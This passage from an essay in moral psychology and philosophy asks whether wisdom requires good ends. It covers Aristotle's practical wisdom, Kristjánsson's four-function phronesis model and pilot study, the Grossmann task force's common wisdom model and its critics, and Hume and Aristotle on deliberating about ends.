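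## The Aristotelian view that wisdom requires good character

Sternberg's theory requires a wise person to aim at the common good. Aristotle went further and thought that only a person of good character could have practical wisdom (*phronesis*), his term for excellence in deciding how to act. Unlike an aim, which a person can adopt briefly, character includes what she wants, notices and feels over many years.

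### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts practical wisdom with cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to work out how to reach whatever goal one has. In a passage that Kristjánsson and colleagues quote, he praises cleverness when the goal is fine and calls it unscrupulousness when the goal is base. Practically wise people are clever too, since good intentions achieve little without skill. But they also have good goals, which come from moral virtues such as justice, courage and honesty.

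Aristotle argues in chapters 12 and 13 that practical wisdom and the moral virtues need each other. Practical wisdom needs the virtues because vice distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing, so a greedy person may reason expertly towards the wrong goal. The virtues need practical wisdom because good habits alone don't settle hard cases. Kristjánsson, Darnell and colleagues observe in *Phronesis* (2020), a University of Birmingham research report, that honesty is hard to learn, but that it is harder still to know what to do when honesty clashes with considerateness. Children with good habits also depend on reasons their parents and teachers give them. As they develop practical wisdom, they examine those reasons and make them their own.

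The developer's adviser in the clinic case is clever, and so is the residents' adviser, who needs skill to find a cheaper building. But the developer's adviser lacks practical wisdom because he isn't just. A just person would be troubled that a sick patient might lose her doctor and would treat this as a reason to look for another plan, while he treats it only as a possible source of protest. He would not become wise if the residents hired him. He would pursue a good aim with the same skill, but he would drop it when the contract ended.

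Aristotle also writes that whoever has practical wisdom has all the moral virtues. Read strictly, this would mean that hardly anyone is wise, and the residents' adviser would not count as wise if she were stingy with her friends. Kristjánsson and colleagues take him to mean that a wise person can draw on the whole range of virtues and coordinate them. They also treat practical wisdom as a matter of degree, so someone can have a fair amount of it without being morally perfect.

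### The four functions

Aristotle said little about how practical wisdom works in the mind. Kristjánsson and colleagues fill this gap with a psychological model that gives practical wisdom four functions. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues first set out the model in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (2019).

The *constitutive function* is the ability to see what matters ethically in a situation and what kind of response it calls for. An adviser with this ability who is looking at falling attendance figures might notice that the patients who still come are the ones who cannot travel.

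The *integrative function* is deciding what to do when virtues conflict. In *Practical wisdom in medicine*, Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin describe a physician who suspects that a close colleague comes to work drunk. She could report him at once or speak to him privately first. A person can sometimes satisfy both virtues, for example by being honest in a compassionate way, but sometimes has to put one ahead of the other, as when telling a white lie out of compassion.

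The *blueprint function* is having a general understanding of what makes a life go well and trying to live up to it. An ordinary person with a good upbringing can have it without a philosophical theory. For instance, the residents' adviser might understand that an old man's independence matters more than a quick end to a dispute, and want to be someone who acts on that.

The *emotional regulative function* brings feelings into line with a sound view of the situation, rather than suppressing them. Kristjánsson and colleagues follow Aristotle in holding that every emotion contains a judgement, which a person can correct. If the adviser is furious with the developer after a rude meeting, she can ask herself what prompted the anger. Once she sees that his rudeness has no bearing on his offer, she may calm down without forcing herself. The same function can also require more feeling, for instance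 if she has grown bored with the patients' complaints.

The first two functions don't exclude the developer's adviser. In their 2020 report, Kristjánsson and colleagues accept that someone could perform both and still be vicious, which is why they add the other two. But the adviser may also have a picture of a good life, one of wealth and winning, and his feelings may fit it. The model excludes him only if that picture is mistaken, so it depends on a view of what a good life contains.

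The psychologist Tobias Krettenauer has suggested that practical wisdom itself consists of the first two functions and that the others are preconditions for it. Kristjánsson and colleagues concede that this would be simpler in theory, but they keep all four functions because they want a model that psychologists can use. The choice matters more for a definition of wisdom than they allow. In Krettenauer's version, a bad person could have the whole intellectual skill and fail to count as wise only because he lacks the preconditions. A defender of the procedural conception could accept that description of the skill and disagree only about whether to call him wise.

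### What moves a wise person to act

The best argument for the Aristotelian view is that it explains why a wise person acts on her conclusions. People often know what is right but fail to do it. The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the evidence in 1980 and found that moral reasoning predicted moral behaviour modestly at best. Psychologists have looked for what connects the two ever since, and Kristjánsson and colleagues propose that practical wisdom does.

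Suppose the residents' adviser concludes that the council should move the clinic, then learns that the mayor, who awards future contracts, wants it closed. An account of her reasoning explains how she reached her conclusion, but not why she would put it in writing. On the four-function model, she has two motives for doing so. One comes from the particular virtues, through the emotions that belong to them. Because she is just, she wants the patients to get what they deserve. The other comes from her blueprint, since she doesn't think a person who changes her advice to please a mayor is living well.

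The two motives also affect each other. Although Aristotle sometimes says that deliberation concerns only means, Kristjánsson and colleagues hold that reflection changes what a person wants. A girl whose parents taught her to be fair may want to be fair out of habit. When she later understands why fairness matters and chooses it for its own sake, she has a new desire, not just a better justification for the old one.

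This account fits the ordinary expectation that wise people do more than think well. Kristjánsson and colleagues think the common wisdom model, by comparison, leaves motivation unexplained. But a defender of the procedural conception can explain the adviser's courage just as well by saying that she reasons wisely and is also a good person. The developer's adviser has a motive too, his fee. Action always requires some motive, but that doesn't make the motive part of wisdom.

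Even people who accept the Aristotelian view face a further difficulty. De Caro, Navarini and Vaccarezza (2024), in *Why Practical Wisdom Cannot be Eliminated*, point out that someone could score highly on moral perception, deliberation, emotion and motivation and still fail to act wisely through weakness of will. For example, an adviser might want to write an honest report but lose her nerve.

### The pilot study

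The Birmingham team tested the model on 285 British adult students and 207 pupils aged 15 to 17 from 15 secondary schools. The study appears in a 2020 report by Kristjánsson and colleagues and in Darnell, Fowers and Kristjánsson's *A multifunction approach to assessing Aristotelian phronesis* (2022). Participants read two dilemmas, one about friends who cheat in a test and one about whether to dismiss a friend who is the weakest worker, and filled in questionnaires about themselves. The team had no ready-made test of practical wisdom, so it used existing or adapted measures to approximate each function.

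| Function | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Seeing what is ethically salient | How well participants identified the conflict in each dilemma, and whether they picked the same relevant virtues as an expert panel |
| Integrating conflicting virtues | Whether the actions and justifications they ranked best and worst matched an expert panel's view of what was acceptable |
| Holding a blueprint of a flourishing life | How much qualities such as honesty and kindness mattered to their sense of self and their self-esteem |
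| Bringing reason into emotion | How they rated their own empathy and perspective-taking |

The researchers then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for testing whether proposed hidden factors can account for the pattern of scores. They proposed one hidden factor for each function and a single factor, which they called phronesis, behind all four. They expected phronesis to predict prosocial behaviour.

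The model fitted the adults' scores well. On one common index, where 1 is a perfect fit and the researchers wanted more than .90, it reached .95 for the adults and .93 for the adolescents. On another, which measures the remaining error and which the researchers wanted below .06, the model was borderline for the adults at .06 and missed the standard for the adolescents at .08. In both groups, people who scored higher on the phronesis factor reported more prosocial tendencies, and this link remained when the researchers took personality into account.

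They had to change the model to get these results. In the adolescent group, they moved one measure of moral self-image from the blueprint to the emotional function. In both groups, they removed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which covers the four features that both advisers at the clinic could show and a fifth, looking at the situation as an outsider would. They had expected the scale to help measure the integrative function, but it produced a negative variance, which is mathematically impossible and usually means that a model doesn't fit the data. This is too weak to show that wise reasoning and practical wisdom are different things, because the team had altered the scale. Participants normally answer it about an experience of their own, but here they had to imagine themselves in someone else's dilemma.

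The study also doesn't establish that practical wisdom leads people to act well. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they asked participants how helpful they were and didn't observe them helping anyone. A person who describes herself as sympathetic will probably describe herself as helpful too. Some of the measures also don't closely match the functions they are meant to represent. Someone can value honesty without any idea of what makes a life flourish, and can feel empathy without being able to correct a misplaced emotion.

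In *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) developed a shorter test and found ten components instead of the model's four. They used nationally representative samples from Britain and the United States, about 4,000 people in all according to the Jubilee Centre's *New Short Phronesis Measure*. According to the Jubilee Centre's summary of an earlier study in the same project, adults were better than adolescents at weighing moral considerations, as Aristotle would have expected. But adolescents were better at moral perception, although he thought that young people lacked the experience to know particular situations well.

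### Disagreement about flourishing

The model excludes the developer's adviser because his idea of a good life is wrong, but people disagree about what a good life is. Even Aristotle's followers disagree with him. Kristjánsson and colleagues do not share his view that contemplating unchanging things ranks above practical activity, and they reject his belief that women and non-Greeks were inferior.

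They reply, as moral realists, that there are facts about how to live well and that people can disagree about facts. They add that flourishing takes different forms in different lives. Large-scale generosity is a virtue only for the rich, for example, and a professional athlete should eat differently from a beginner. They also argue that psychologists who avoid taking a moral position usually take one without noticing. Calling a trait "mature" or "adaptive" implies that it is good, and letting each participant decide what counts as moral gives priority to individual autonomy.

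The last reply fairly criticizes their rivals, but it doesn't show that their own account of flourishing is correct. The point about different lives deals well with differences in circumstances but less well with differences in conviction, such as a believer's view that obedience to God matters more than a well-rounded life. In practice, the pilot study relied on panels of experts to decide which answers were good. Specialists in moral psychology and virtue ethics chose the relevant virtues, and a panel of priests or trade unionists might have chosen differently.

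Critics also object that a person who aims at flourishing is only looking after herself. Kristjánsson and colleagues answer that Aristotle treats friends and close relations as "other selves", so their good is part of one's own. This answer is more convincing for relatives than for patients at a city clinic, most of whom are strangers to the adviser, so her concern for them has to come from justice.

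### One trait or several

In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian Miller (2021) takes seriously the possibility that practical wisdom doesn't exist. As De Caro and colleagues explain, he counts seven functions that philosophers have attributed to it, including setting ends, finding means, knowing the reasons for an action and handling conflicts. He sees no justification for assigning such different tasks to a single trait, or for including these tasks and leaving out others. He also worries that the virtues would be left without a function. If an honest person knows through practical wisdom when to speak, what to say and why, it is unclear what her honesty contributes.

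Kristjánsson and Fowers replied in 2022 by comparing practical wisdom to the decathlon, which consists of ten events but is more than a list of them. Theories of the long jump and the javelin don't add up to a theory of how to win a decathlon. The comparison shows that a composite can be worth studying in its own right. It doesn't remove the worry that the choice of components is arbitrary, because sports officials chose the ten events and could have chosen others.

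A better reply comes from the team's discussion of a proposal by the psychologist Robert McGrath. He suggested that three ordinary strengths of character, prudence, judgement and perspective, could together perform the functions of practical wisdom. Kristjánsson and colleagues think that when these strengths favour different choices, a higher virtue is needed to resolve the conflict. People do need some way to coordinate their strengths. But the developer's adviser also coordinates his abilities, so this need doesn't by itself show that whatever does the coordinating must be good.

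De Caro and colleagues defend practical wisdom differently, by giving up the idea that the virtues are separate from it. In their view, practical wisdom is the one central virtue, and honesty and courage are practical wisdom exercised in particular areas of life. They accept Miller's point that this leaves the individual virtues with no role of their own, but they consider it a finding about the virtues rather than an objection.

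### Whether psychology already has the concepts

In a 2019 commentary, the psychologist Daniel Lapsley questioned whether his colleagues need Aristotle's vocabulary, since they already have theories of metacognition and of how people interpret social situations. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, he also doubted that a strong moral identity is always good. This is a problem for a model that uses moral identity to measure the blueprint, because people who pride themselves on their principles can be self-righteous.

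Kristjánsson and colleagues replied in 2020 that the existing theories might serve the same purpose as their model, but that researchers had not tested most of them the way the pilot study tested theirs. They later proposed testing whether their model predicts moral behaviour better than existing measures of wisdom do. The pilot study did not make this comparison, so its evidence doesn't rule out Lapsley's view.

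In 2021, Lapsley argued that if psychologists can translate practical wisdom fully into their own terms, the concept is superfluous, and if they can't, it is unclear what it explains. De Caro and colleagues reply that practical wisdom concerns what a person ought to do, which no description of what people actually do can replace. They compare the wise person to a wine critic. A blind tasting can test whether a critic recognises a Burgundy, but judging whether the wine is good is a different kind of task. They conclude that psychologists can partly measure abilities such as moral perception, but can only evaluate practical wisdom itself, not measure it. If so, a test could establish that both advisers perceive and deliberate well, but someone with moral views of her own would still have to judge which of them is wise.

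## The common model of wisdom and perspectival metacognition

By 2019 psychologists had several models of wisdom, including the Berlin criteria, Sternberg's balance theory and Ardelt's three dimensions, and some wanted to add Aristotle's. According to the Journal Entries podcast page *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann*, they disagreed about what wisdom is, how to measure it, how it develops and how it varies between cultures. In July 2019 a group of researchers called the Wisdom Task Force met in Toronto to look for common ground.

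### How the task force defined wisdom

Grossmann and nine colleagues published the result as *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). The group included people who had defined wisdom quite differently, such as Ardelt and Grossmann. They surveyed scientists who study wisdom and related subjects, partly with open-ended questions, and settled their own disputes by discussion.

The common wisdom model rests on the conclusion that researchers' approaches to wisdom converge on metacognition with a moral grounding, applied to reasoning and problem-solving. The model concerns situations that can affect other people, so a chess player who double-checks a calculation is monitoring her thinking but isn't showing wisdom in the model's sense. It has two components, *moral aspirations* and *perspectival metacognition*.

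*A common model of wisdom* (Progress Focused, 2020), a blog summary of the article, divides the moral component into three parts. A wise person balances her own interests with those of others, pursues truth rather than being dishonest, and is oriented towards shared humanity, which presumably means regarding strangers and opponents as people like herself. The developer's adviser in the clinic case might meet the second condition, since he need not lie to anyone. He fails the first because he gives the residents' interests no weight of their own, and he probably fails the third.

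In Cybozu's interview *Wisdom Isn't What You Think, It's How You Think*, Grossmann explains why he uses the word "aspirations". People often want to do good but can't, because circumstances prevent it or because two moral aims conflict, as when cooperating with others gets in the way of pursuing the truth. The residents' adviser can therefore be wise even if the council ignores her. Grossmann names moral aspirations as one of two sets of features of wisdom in the interview, although its title makes wisdom sound purely procedural.

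Moral aspirations made up half of the core that the task force agreed on, so the core was not value-free. Anyone who cites the common model to support a value-neutral definition of wisdom has to leave out the moral half.

Removing the moral half of the model without also removing part of the metacognitive half would be difficult, because balancing interests belongs to both. Progress Focused lists it under morality, but Glück, in a commentary on the model, also finds a search for balance between divergent interests among its metacognitive features. Balancing interests can be an intellectual task, as when a mediator works out which arrangement both sides would sign, or a moral one, as when someone gives up part of her own share because the other side needs it more.

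### Six strategies for handling viewpoints

Johnson and colleagues, including Grossmann, give the most recent account of perspectival metacognition as part of their proposal for AI systems. They distinguish two levels of strategy. An *object-level strategy* produces a possible answer to a problem. It may be a rule of thumb, a story about how things will turn out, or a calculation. People have many of these strategies, and they often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost."

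*Metacognitive strategies* manage object-level strategies by finding the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the result makes sense. Perspectival metacognition helps with all three tasks through six strategies for dealing with different points of view.

Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a cardiologist who needs four metacognitive strategies to treat one patient. She shows *intellectual humility*, awareness of what one does and doesn't know, when she realises that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms. She uses *perspective seeking*, drawing on several points of view, when she calls in the junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She uses *context adaptability*, identifying what makes a situation similar to or different from others, when she considers whether something unusual about this patient limits the relevance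 of what her colleague knows. Finally, she shows *epistemic deference*, willingness to rely on someone else's expertise, when she adopts his view.

The order is important here. If Daphne had deferred before considering the context, she would have been merely trusting, and if she had stopped at humility, the patient would have gone untreated.

*Scenario flexibility* means considering the different ways a situation could develop. Ron, the political consultant, imagines his candidate losing as well as winning. *Viewpoint balancing* means recognising diverging interests and integrating them. Willa could use it to find a compromise between her quarrelling children. She could also use it to notice if one child were taking advantage of the other, in which case her usual advice to put the relationship first would be bad.

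The developer's adviser can use five of the six strategies without difficulty. He can even practise epistemic deference, by accepting a nurse's opinion about which patients are likely to protest. Only viewpoint balancing is in doubt, because he accounts for the residents' interests in his plan but gives them no weight in choosing its goal.

### What researchers agree on

Dilip Jeste, Monika Ardelt and colleagues surveyed experts before the task force did. In their study, published in 2010, 30 experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics for wisdom, from 1 (definitely not important) to 9 (definitely important). Glück lists the 19 characteristics that averaged at least 8. The table groups most of them by subject.

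| Subject | Characteristics and average ratings |
|---|---|
| Knowing one's own mind and its limits | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge (8.8); self-reflection (8.6); self-insight (8.6); acceptance of uncertainty (8.4) |
| Living with differences | Tolerance of differences among others (8.5); tolerance of ambivalence (8.3); value relativism (8.2) |
| Experience of life | Maturity gained with experience (8.6); rich knowledge of life (8.4); practical life skills (8.1) |
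| Morality | Sense of justice or fairness (8.4); ethical conduct (8.2) |
| Emotion | Empathy (8.3); emotional regulation (8.0) |

Intellectual humility ranked first, which suits the procedural conception, but justice was only 0.4 points behind. Glück finds much overlap with the task force's results, since most of the items fit under either perspectival metacognition or moral grounding. The two surveys are not fully independent, because Ardelt took part in both projects. The 2010 ratings also measure importance, not necessity, so an expert could give justice an 8 and still believe that an unjust person can be wise.

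In the later *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey* (Grossmann, 2021), 135 scholars in psychology, moral philosophy, education and cognitive science answered a direct question about whether morality is necessary for wisdom. Almost half said it is, and about a quarter called it a precursor of wisdom. About one in six thought that wisdom is sufficient for morality, so that a wise person would always be moral. Of the 92 who answered a separate open-ended question, more than half indicated that wisdom depends on moral intentions, and fewer than half that it depends on moral actions.

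Neither side can claim a consensus on these figures. A definition without moral ends would contradict the views of nearly half of the respondents, but the others were unwilling to say that wisdom requires such ends. Moral philosophers and wisdom researchers were more inclined than moral, social and personality psychologists to think morality necessary, and Grossmann wondered whether those two groups had "skin in the game". He also warned that the sample was not representative, partly because he ran the survey only in English.

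Respondents also commented on the common model, although only 43 of 152 knew it. They were most likely to agree with its emphasis on metacognition. They disagreed more about its moral component, which some thought was described in too little detail and others thought was irrelevant to wisdom.

In a note in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, the task force reported "minor divergence" among its members over details of the moral grounding. Some divergence is unsurprising, since the group included Ardelt. Her definition of wisdom requires compassionate love, but a person can balance her interests with her neighbour's out of fairness, without feeling much for him. The comments from 2021 suggest a wider divergence in the field over whether morality matters to wisdom at all.

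### Critics of the model

In *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, one of nine critical commentaries published alongside the 2020 article, Lees and Young (2020) argue that the model never explains how its two components are related. At first the components seem independent, so a person could have plenty of one and little of the other. Someone with moral aspirations but poor metacognition would mean well but do harm. Someone with good metacognition but little moral aspiration would resemble a "Machiavellian-like" manipulator, as would a more ruthless version of the developer's adviser.

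Elsewhere, however, Grossmann and his co-authors present moral aspirations as the motive for using perspectival metacognition, and sometimes they present metacognition as a requirement for acting on moral aspirations. Lees and Young point out that how the two components are related matters to anyone who wants to make people wiser. A teacher has to work on both if they are independent, but could concentrate on metacognition if it leads to moral aspirations.

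The relationship between the components matters just as much for the question of neutrality. If people seldom consider other viewpoints unless they care about others, then skilful but selfish reasoners should be rare, and few of them would count as wise under a definition that mentioned only reasoning. Such people could be common if the components are independent.

Lees and Young also object that the model leaves out *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Its perspectival metacognition covers only thinking about one's own thinking. They discuss an example from the 2020 article, in which a man has to deliver wedding rings but can get a train ticket only by stealing one from a distracted, wealthy-looking passenger. An unwise person would think only that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one would also consider his loyalty to his friends.

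Lees and Young doubt that this is metacognition, since a diner who weighs taste against health also compares two considerations without thinking about her own thoughts. They also ask how the man would realize that loyalty was at stake. Most likely he would imagine how his friends would feel if the rings didn't arrive, and that requires theory of mind.

Lees and Young are right that it is hard to consider other people's viewpoints without working out what those people think, but adding theory of mind would do little to strengthen the model's moral half. They expect theory of mind to connect metacognition with morality, because judging whether an action is harmful usually involves judging how someone else will feel. The developer's adviser is very good at judging how others will feel. He knows that the closure will frighten an elderly patient, and he uses that to decide who should break the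 news to her.

They also suggest that wise people should judge what people think and feel more accurately than others do, but they knew of no research that tested this directly. If researchers found such a link, it would be evidence about skill, which both a good adviser and a manipulator need.

Glück fully accepts the moral component. She proposes testing any supposed part of wisdom with three questions: whether a person can be wise without it, whether a person can have it without being wise, and whether increasing it would increase wisdom. For moral grounding, her answers are no, yes and probably yes. Gratitude fails the test, because many grateful people aren't wise and making someone more grateful is unlikely to make her wiser. The questions help to separate the parts of wisdom from traits that often accompany it, but the answers depend on the judgement of the person giving them. A philosopher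 who thinks an evil person can be wise would answer yes to the first question about moral grounding.

Glück's main complaint is that the model describes wise reasoning but omits much of what wise behaviour requires. She writes that after twenty years in the field she can answer a life problem in a way that raters would probably score as wise, yet she still sometimes yells and slams doors. She thinks that to behave wisely, people need to recognise and regulate their feelings, and to feel for others without being overwhelmed. The model includes neither empathy nor emotion regulation, although the experts of 2010 rated both at least 8 on average. She allows that the existing components might implicitly include both, but then those components would be very broad and their names misleading. She suggests calling it a model of wise reasoning instead.

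Kristjánsson and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain what motivates a wise person. Their objection concerns the same gap that Lees and Young noticed, which is that the model doesn't make clear how moral aspirations and metacognition work together.

### The reply to the commentaries

Four members of the task force replied to their critics in *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020). They kept both the moral and metacognitive components, set out to clarify what morality means for wisdom, and expanded on how the two components are related. They defended the model mainly as useful, arguing that it gives researchers a shared language, makes their assumptions clearer and helps them develop better tests and training.

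They were also concerned about jingle-jangle fallacies. People commit the jingle fallacy when they assume two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy when they assume one thing is two because it has two names. It is easy to commit the jingle fallacy with "perspective-taking", which in wisdom research usually means looking at a problem from several points of view, but in research on theory of mind means working out what another person has in mind. Lees and Young acknowledge some early evidence that these are distinct processes.

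A shared vocabulary would help researchers compare their results. But agreeing to use "wisdom" for morally grounded metacognition would not show that wisdom requires morality. Glück questions whether a single model would help research. When she entered the field in 1999, the Berlin model dominated it, and she remembers research becoming richer as rival models appeared.

### Whether expert agreement can settle the definition

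Glück calls the task force's result a "common-denominator model" because it contains the features that all or most of the surveyed researchers accepted. She accepts that agreement among experts should count strongly in a model's favour, but doubts that the model captures the whole of wisdom. A feature that one school of researchers considers essential can be left out because other schools study something else. The result therefore depends on who answered the survey, and because the respondents were anonymous, it is hard to tell how well they represented the different schools.

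Another reason for caution is that researchers who roughly agree about what wisdom is get very different results when they measure it. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, report that scores on different wisdom measures tend to correlate at no more than .30. At that level, scores on one test account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in scores on another, so a person who scores as wise on one may well be average on the other. Depending on the measure, researchers have also found that wisdom rises with age, falls with age, peaks in middle age, dips in middle age or is unrelated to age.

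Glück and Weststrate explain this with the Indian story of the blind men and the elephant. Each man touches one part of the animal, such as the trunk or a leg, and describes the whole elephant based on that part. They argue that researchers have likewise measured different parts of one complex thing, and support this by showing how much the definitions have in common.

However, the story assumes that there is only one elephant. Correlations would also be low if researchers had given the name "wisdom" to several qualities that have little to do with each other. Differences in method probably explain part of the low correlations, since some tests ask people to describe themselves and others ask them to solve a problem. The correlations don't refute the common model, but they mean that agreement on a definition is weak evidence of a single quality behind it.

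Glück and Weststrate's integrative model, which Glück calls the elephant model, is meant to explain the low correlations. It has six components, three of them cognitive: knowledge about life and oneself, metacognitive capacities such as awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, and self-reflection. The others are an exploratory orientation (openness and a wish to understand), concern for others, and emotion regulation. In difficult real-life situations, these last three determine how far a person's cognitive abilities lead to wise behaviour.

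The residents' adviser may know a great deal about neighbourhoods and reason carefully about them, but if the developer insults her at a meeting and she loses her temper, she may stop listening and use none of that knowledge or skill. An adviser who stays calm and kind but knows nothing about health care won't find a good solution either. A test that presents a stranger's problem in a quiet laboratory mainly measures the cognitive components, while many questionnaires measure the other components. The same person can therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

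The developer's adviser lacks concern for others, so in this model his knowledge and reasoning would not lead to wise behaviour. But this conclusion depends on how Glück and Weststrate describe wise behaviour. In their account, wise people let ethical principles guide them and look for solutions that maximise a common good. If wise behaviour includes that aim, concern for others will appear necessary for it. The model can explain how caring helps someone pursue a common good, but not whether pursuing one is part of wisdom.

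Surveys of the public support the experts' emphasis on metacognition in the common model. University of Waterloo's *People seen as wise share these characteristics, according to a new study* describes a project by 26 research institutions, which found that people associate wisdom more with reflection than with social, emotional and moral qualities. Grossmann, its senior author, comments that being seen as caring and moral doesn't compensate for seeming unable to think logically. But his comment concerns kind people who reflect poorly, and the developer's adviser has the opposite combination.

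### Later accounts that put the process first

Since 2020 Grossmann and some of his collaborators have emphasised the process more. In their review article *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate write that the field has moved from "rare exemplars and desired outcomes" to the processes behind sound judgement under uncertainty. They define perspectival metacognition as the capacity to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, coordinate viewpoints, and keep track of uncertainty and change. This definition doesn't mention moral aspirations.

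Grossmann and Weststrate do leave room for values elsewhere. A culture's proverbs, admired figures and standards of judgement suggest what to do, and perspectival metacognition regulates which of these a person uses in a given situation. They also discuss evidence linking wise processes to cooperation and better relationships. Concern for others can therefore come from a person's culture or be one of the benefits of thinking wisely. On this account, someone whose surroundings had taught him only to win could manage his strategies well and still use them to win.

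Johnson and colleagues similarly put process first without claiming that it is all there is to wisdom. Their glossary defines wisdom as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, with no moral condition. But they also state that metacognition "does not exhaust" wisdom and that most models treat concern for others and the common good as central.

Other leading researchers have kept ends in the definition of wisdom. In an early 2026 symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Michel Ferrari, Sternberg's latest theory includes acting for the common good and following the Golden Rule. Glück requires a "greater-good orientation", and adds that anyone who only wants to win an argument lacks the motivation to look for a wise solution. Ferrari, who co-wrote the common model, holds that judgements of wisdom always combine fact and value, though the value need not be a moral one. His example is Einstein,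 whom people regard as wise for discovering deep truths about the universe.

Nic Weststrate co-authored both the process-centred review and the elephant model, which includes concern for others. The two accounts are compatible if the review describes how wise people think and the elephant model describes what they need in order to act wisely. The developer's adviser would then be able to reason wisely but not to act wisely.

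## Whether wisdom judges ends or only chooses means

The developer's adviser reasons skilfully about how to close the clinic, though the closure will harm its patients. If reasoning can find fault with a goal, his is incomplete, because he hasn't assessed whether the clinic should close. If reasoning can only find ways to reach goals it doesn't set, his may be faultless, and whatever is wrong with him lies in his desires or character.

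Philosophers call a goal an *end* and whatever helps to reach it a *means*. Many things are both. A mother may want her daughter to win a music scholarship because it would pay for her education, and everyone agrees that reasoning can show her that the scholarship pays too little. The dispute is about *final ends*, which a person wants for their own sake. This dispute is separate from the one about whether wisdom requires good ends, since someone could think that a wise person must have good ends but gets them from her upbringing.

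For many people, being a good parent is a final end, though a vague one. Suppose Marta wants to be a good parent to Ines, who is twelve and gifted at the piano. Ines practises three hours a day, and lately she has been crying before lessons. Marta has to decide whether Ines should continue.

### Hume on reason and desire

David Hume thought that reason could never settle such a question alone. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reasoning only works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. Neither makes anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the total wouldn't matter to him if he wanted neither. Hume infers that reason can't prevent an action either, because only a contrary desire can oppose a desire.

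Hume's second argument is that anger can't conflict with reason because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world and so can't be false. In this respect, he says, it is like being thirsty or being over five feet tall. He concludes that reason is the "slave of the passions". In his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or even one's own lesser good to one's greater.

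Hume allows that people loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when they choose the wrong means to satisfy it. Marta could be making either mistake. She may want Ines to go on because she believes Ines loves playing, which the crying suggests is false. She may also be wrong about the means, if tired children play worse. Hume thinks desires give way as soon as people see such mistakes, just as a longing for a fruit stops when they learn it tastes bad. But if Marta corrects both mistakes and still cares more about trophies than about her daughter's happiness, she has no false belief left for reason to correct.

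Hume could still think badly of her. He counts kindness to children among the calm passions, which are desires so quiet that people mistake them for reason. If Marta feels that it would be only reasonable to let Ines rest, then on his view kindness is moving her. Hume says a person has "strength of mind" when calm passions usually prevail over violent ones. He can therefore describe a wise parent as well informed, effective and seldom carried away, and can add that she is kind, but he can't say that an unkind parent has reasoned any worse.

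*Instrumentalism* (Fehige, 2001) gives a modern version of this view, on which people can choose means more or less rationally but can't do the same with their ends. Its account of what an end is still leaves room for correction. Roughly, something is dear to a person if the thought of it would please her when she pictured it fully while calm, sober and awake. Marta says that she wants trophies. If she vividly imagines Ines at twenty, with a shelf full of trophies and no wish to touch a piano, the picture may give her no pleasure, in which case trophies were never what she cared about. She would have corrected herself by reflecting, without ranking one end above another, and a mother who was delighted by the same picture would keep trophies as her end.

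### Aristotle on what people deliberate about

Aristotle writes in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.3 that "we deliberate not about ends but about means" (trans. W. D. Ross). A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards from it, much as a geometer analyses a figure, until he reaches something he can do himself, and he begins acting there.

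On a literal reading, Marta takes the goal of bringing Ines up well as given. She decides that this requires confidence, that confidence requires being good at something one enjoys, and that Ines would enjoy the piano more with a gentler teacher. Her search ends when she phones one. If there is no such teacher in town, she gives up that plan and looks for another. She never asks whether bringing a child up well means making her a prizewinner.

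So far this resembles Hume's view, but Aristotle thinks that people can be wrong about their ends. In the next chapter he says that everyone wishes for what seems good to them, and that what seems good depends on their character. A good person sees what is truly good, as a healthy body benefits from food that is truly wholesome. Most mistakes come from pleasure, which seems good even when it isn't. If Marta is vain, trophies will seem good to her, and deliberating about how to win them won't reveal her mistake, because she would need a better character to see it.

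Even the literal reading doesn't make wisdom value-neutral. In Book VI, Aristotle counts deliberation as excellent only if it tends to attain what is good, so mere cleverness isn't enough.

Other passages count against the literal reading. In Book VI, chapter 5, Aristotle says that a person of practical wisdom deliberates well about the good life in general, not only about health or strength. A doctor knows fairly well what health is before he looks for a treatment, but someone who wants a good life has to work out what one contains. The translation also matters. Ross has "means" where *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance* has "what conduces to the end", and a thing can conduce to an end by being part of it. But Aristotle also writes, in favor of the literal reading, that virtue makes the goal correct while practical wisdom makes correct what leads to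 it. Scholars still disagree about how strictly he meant this.

### Making a vague end definite

The title of Aurel Kolnai's paper *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) contradicts Aristotle's sentence. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued instead that Aristotle himself had more than means in mind. Some things are means to an end, as a cloak is to keeping warm. Others promote an end because having them counts as achieving it, wholly or in part, and Wiggins calls these constituents of the end. The money Marta spends on lessons is a means, whereas an evening spent listening to what is upsetting Ines is part of being a good parent. In deciding what the parts are, a person decides what the end is. Wiggins concludes that for Aristotle, finding and specifying the end is an intellectual problem and belongs to practical wisdom.

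An engineering example shows why vague ends need this kind of thought. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) describes Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers would enter a destination and ride there without stops or changes. A commuter might say "build it", but no supplier could bid on a part because nobody had finished deciding what to build. An instruction to be a good parent is similarly vague, and Marta could make it more definite in several ways.

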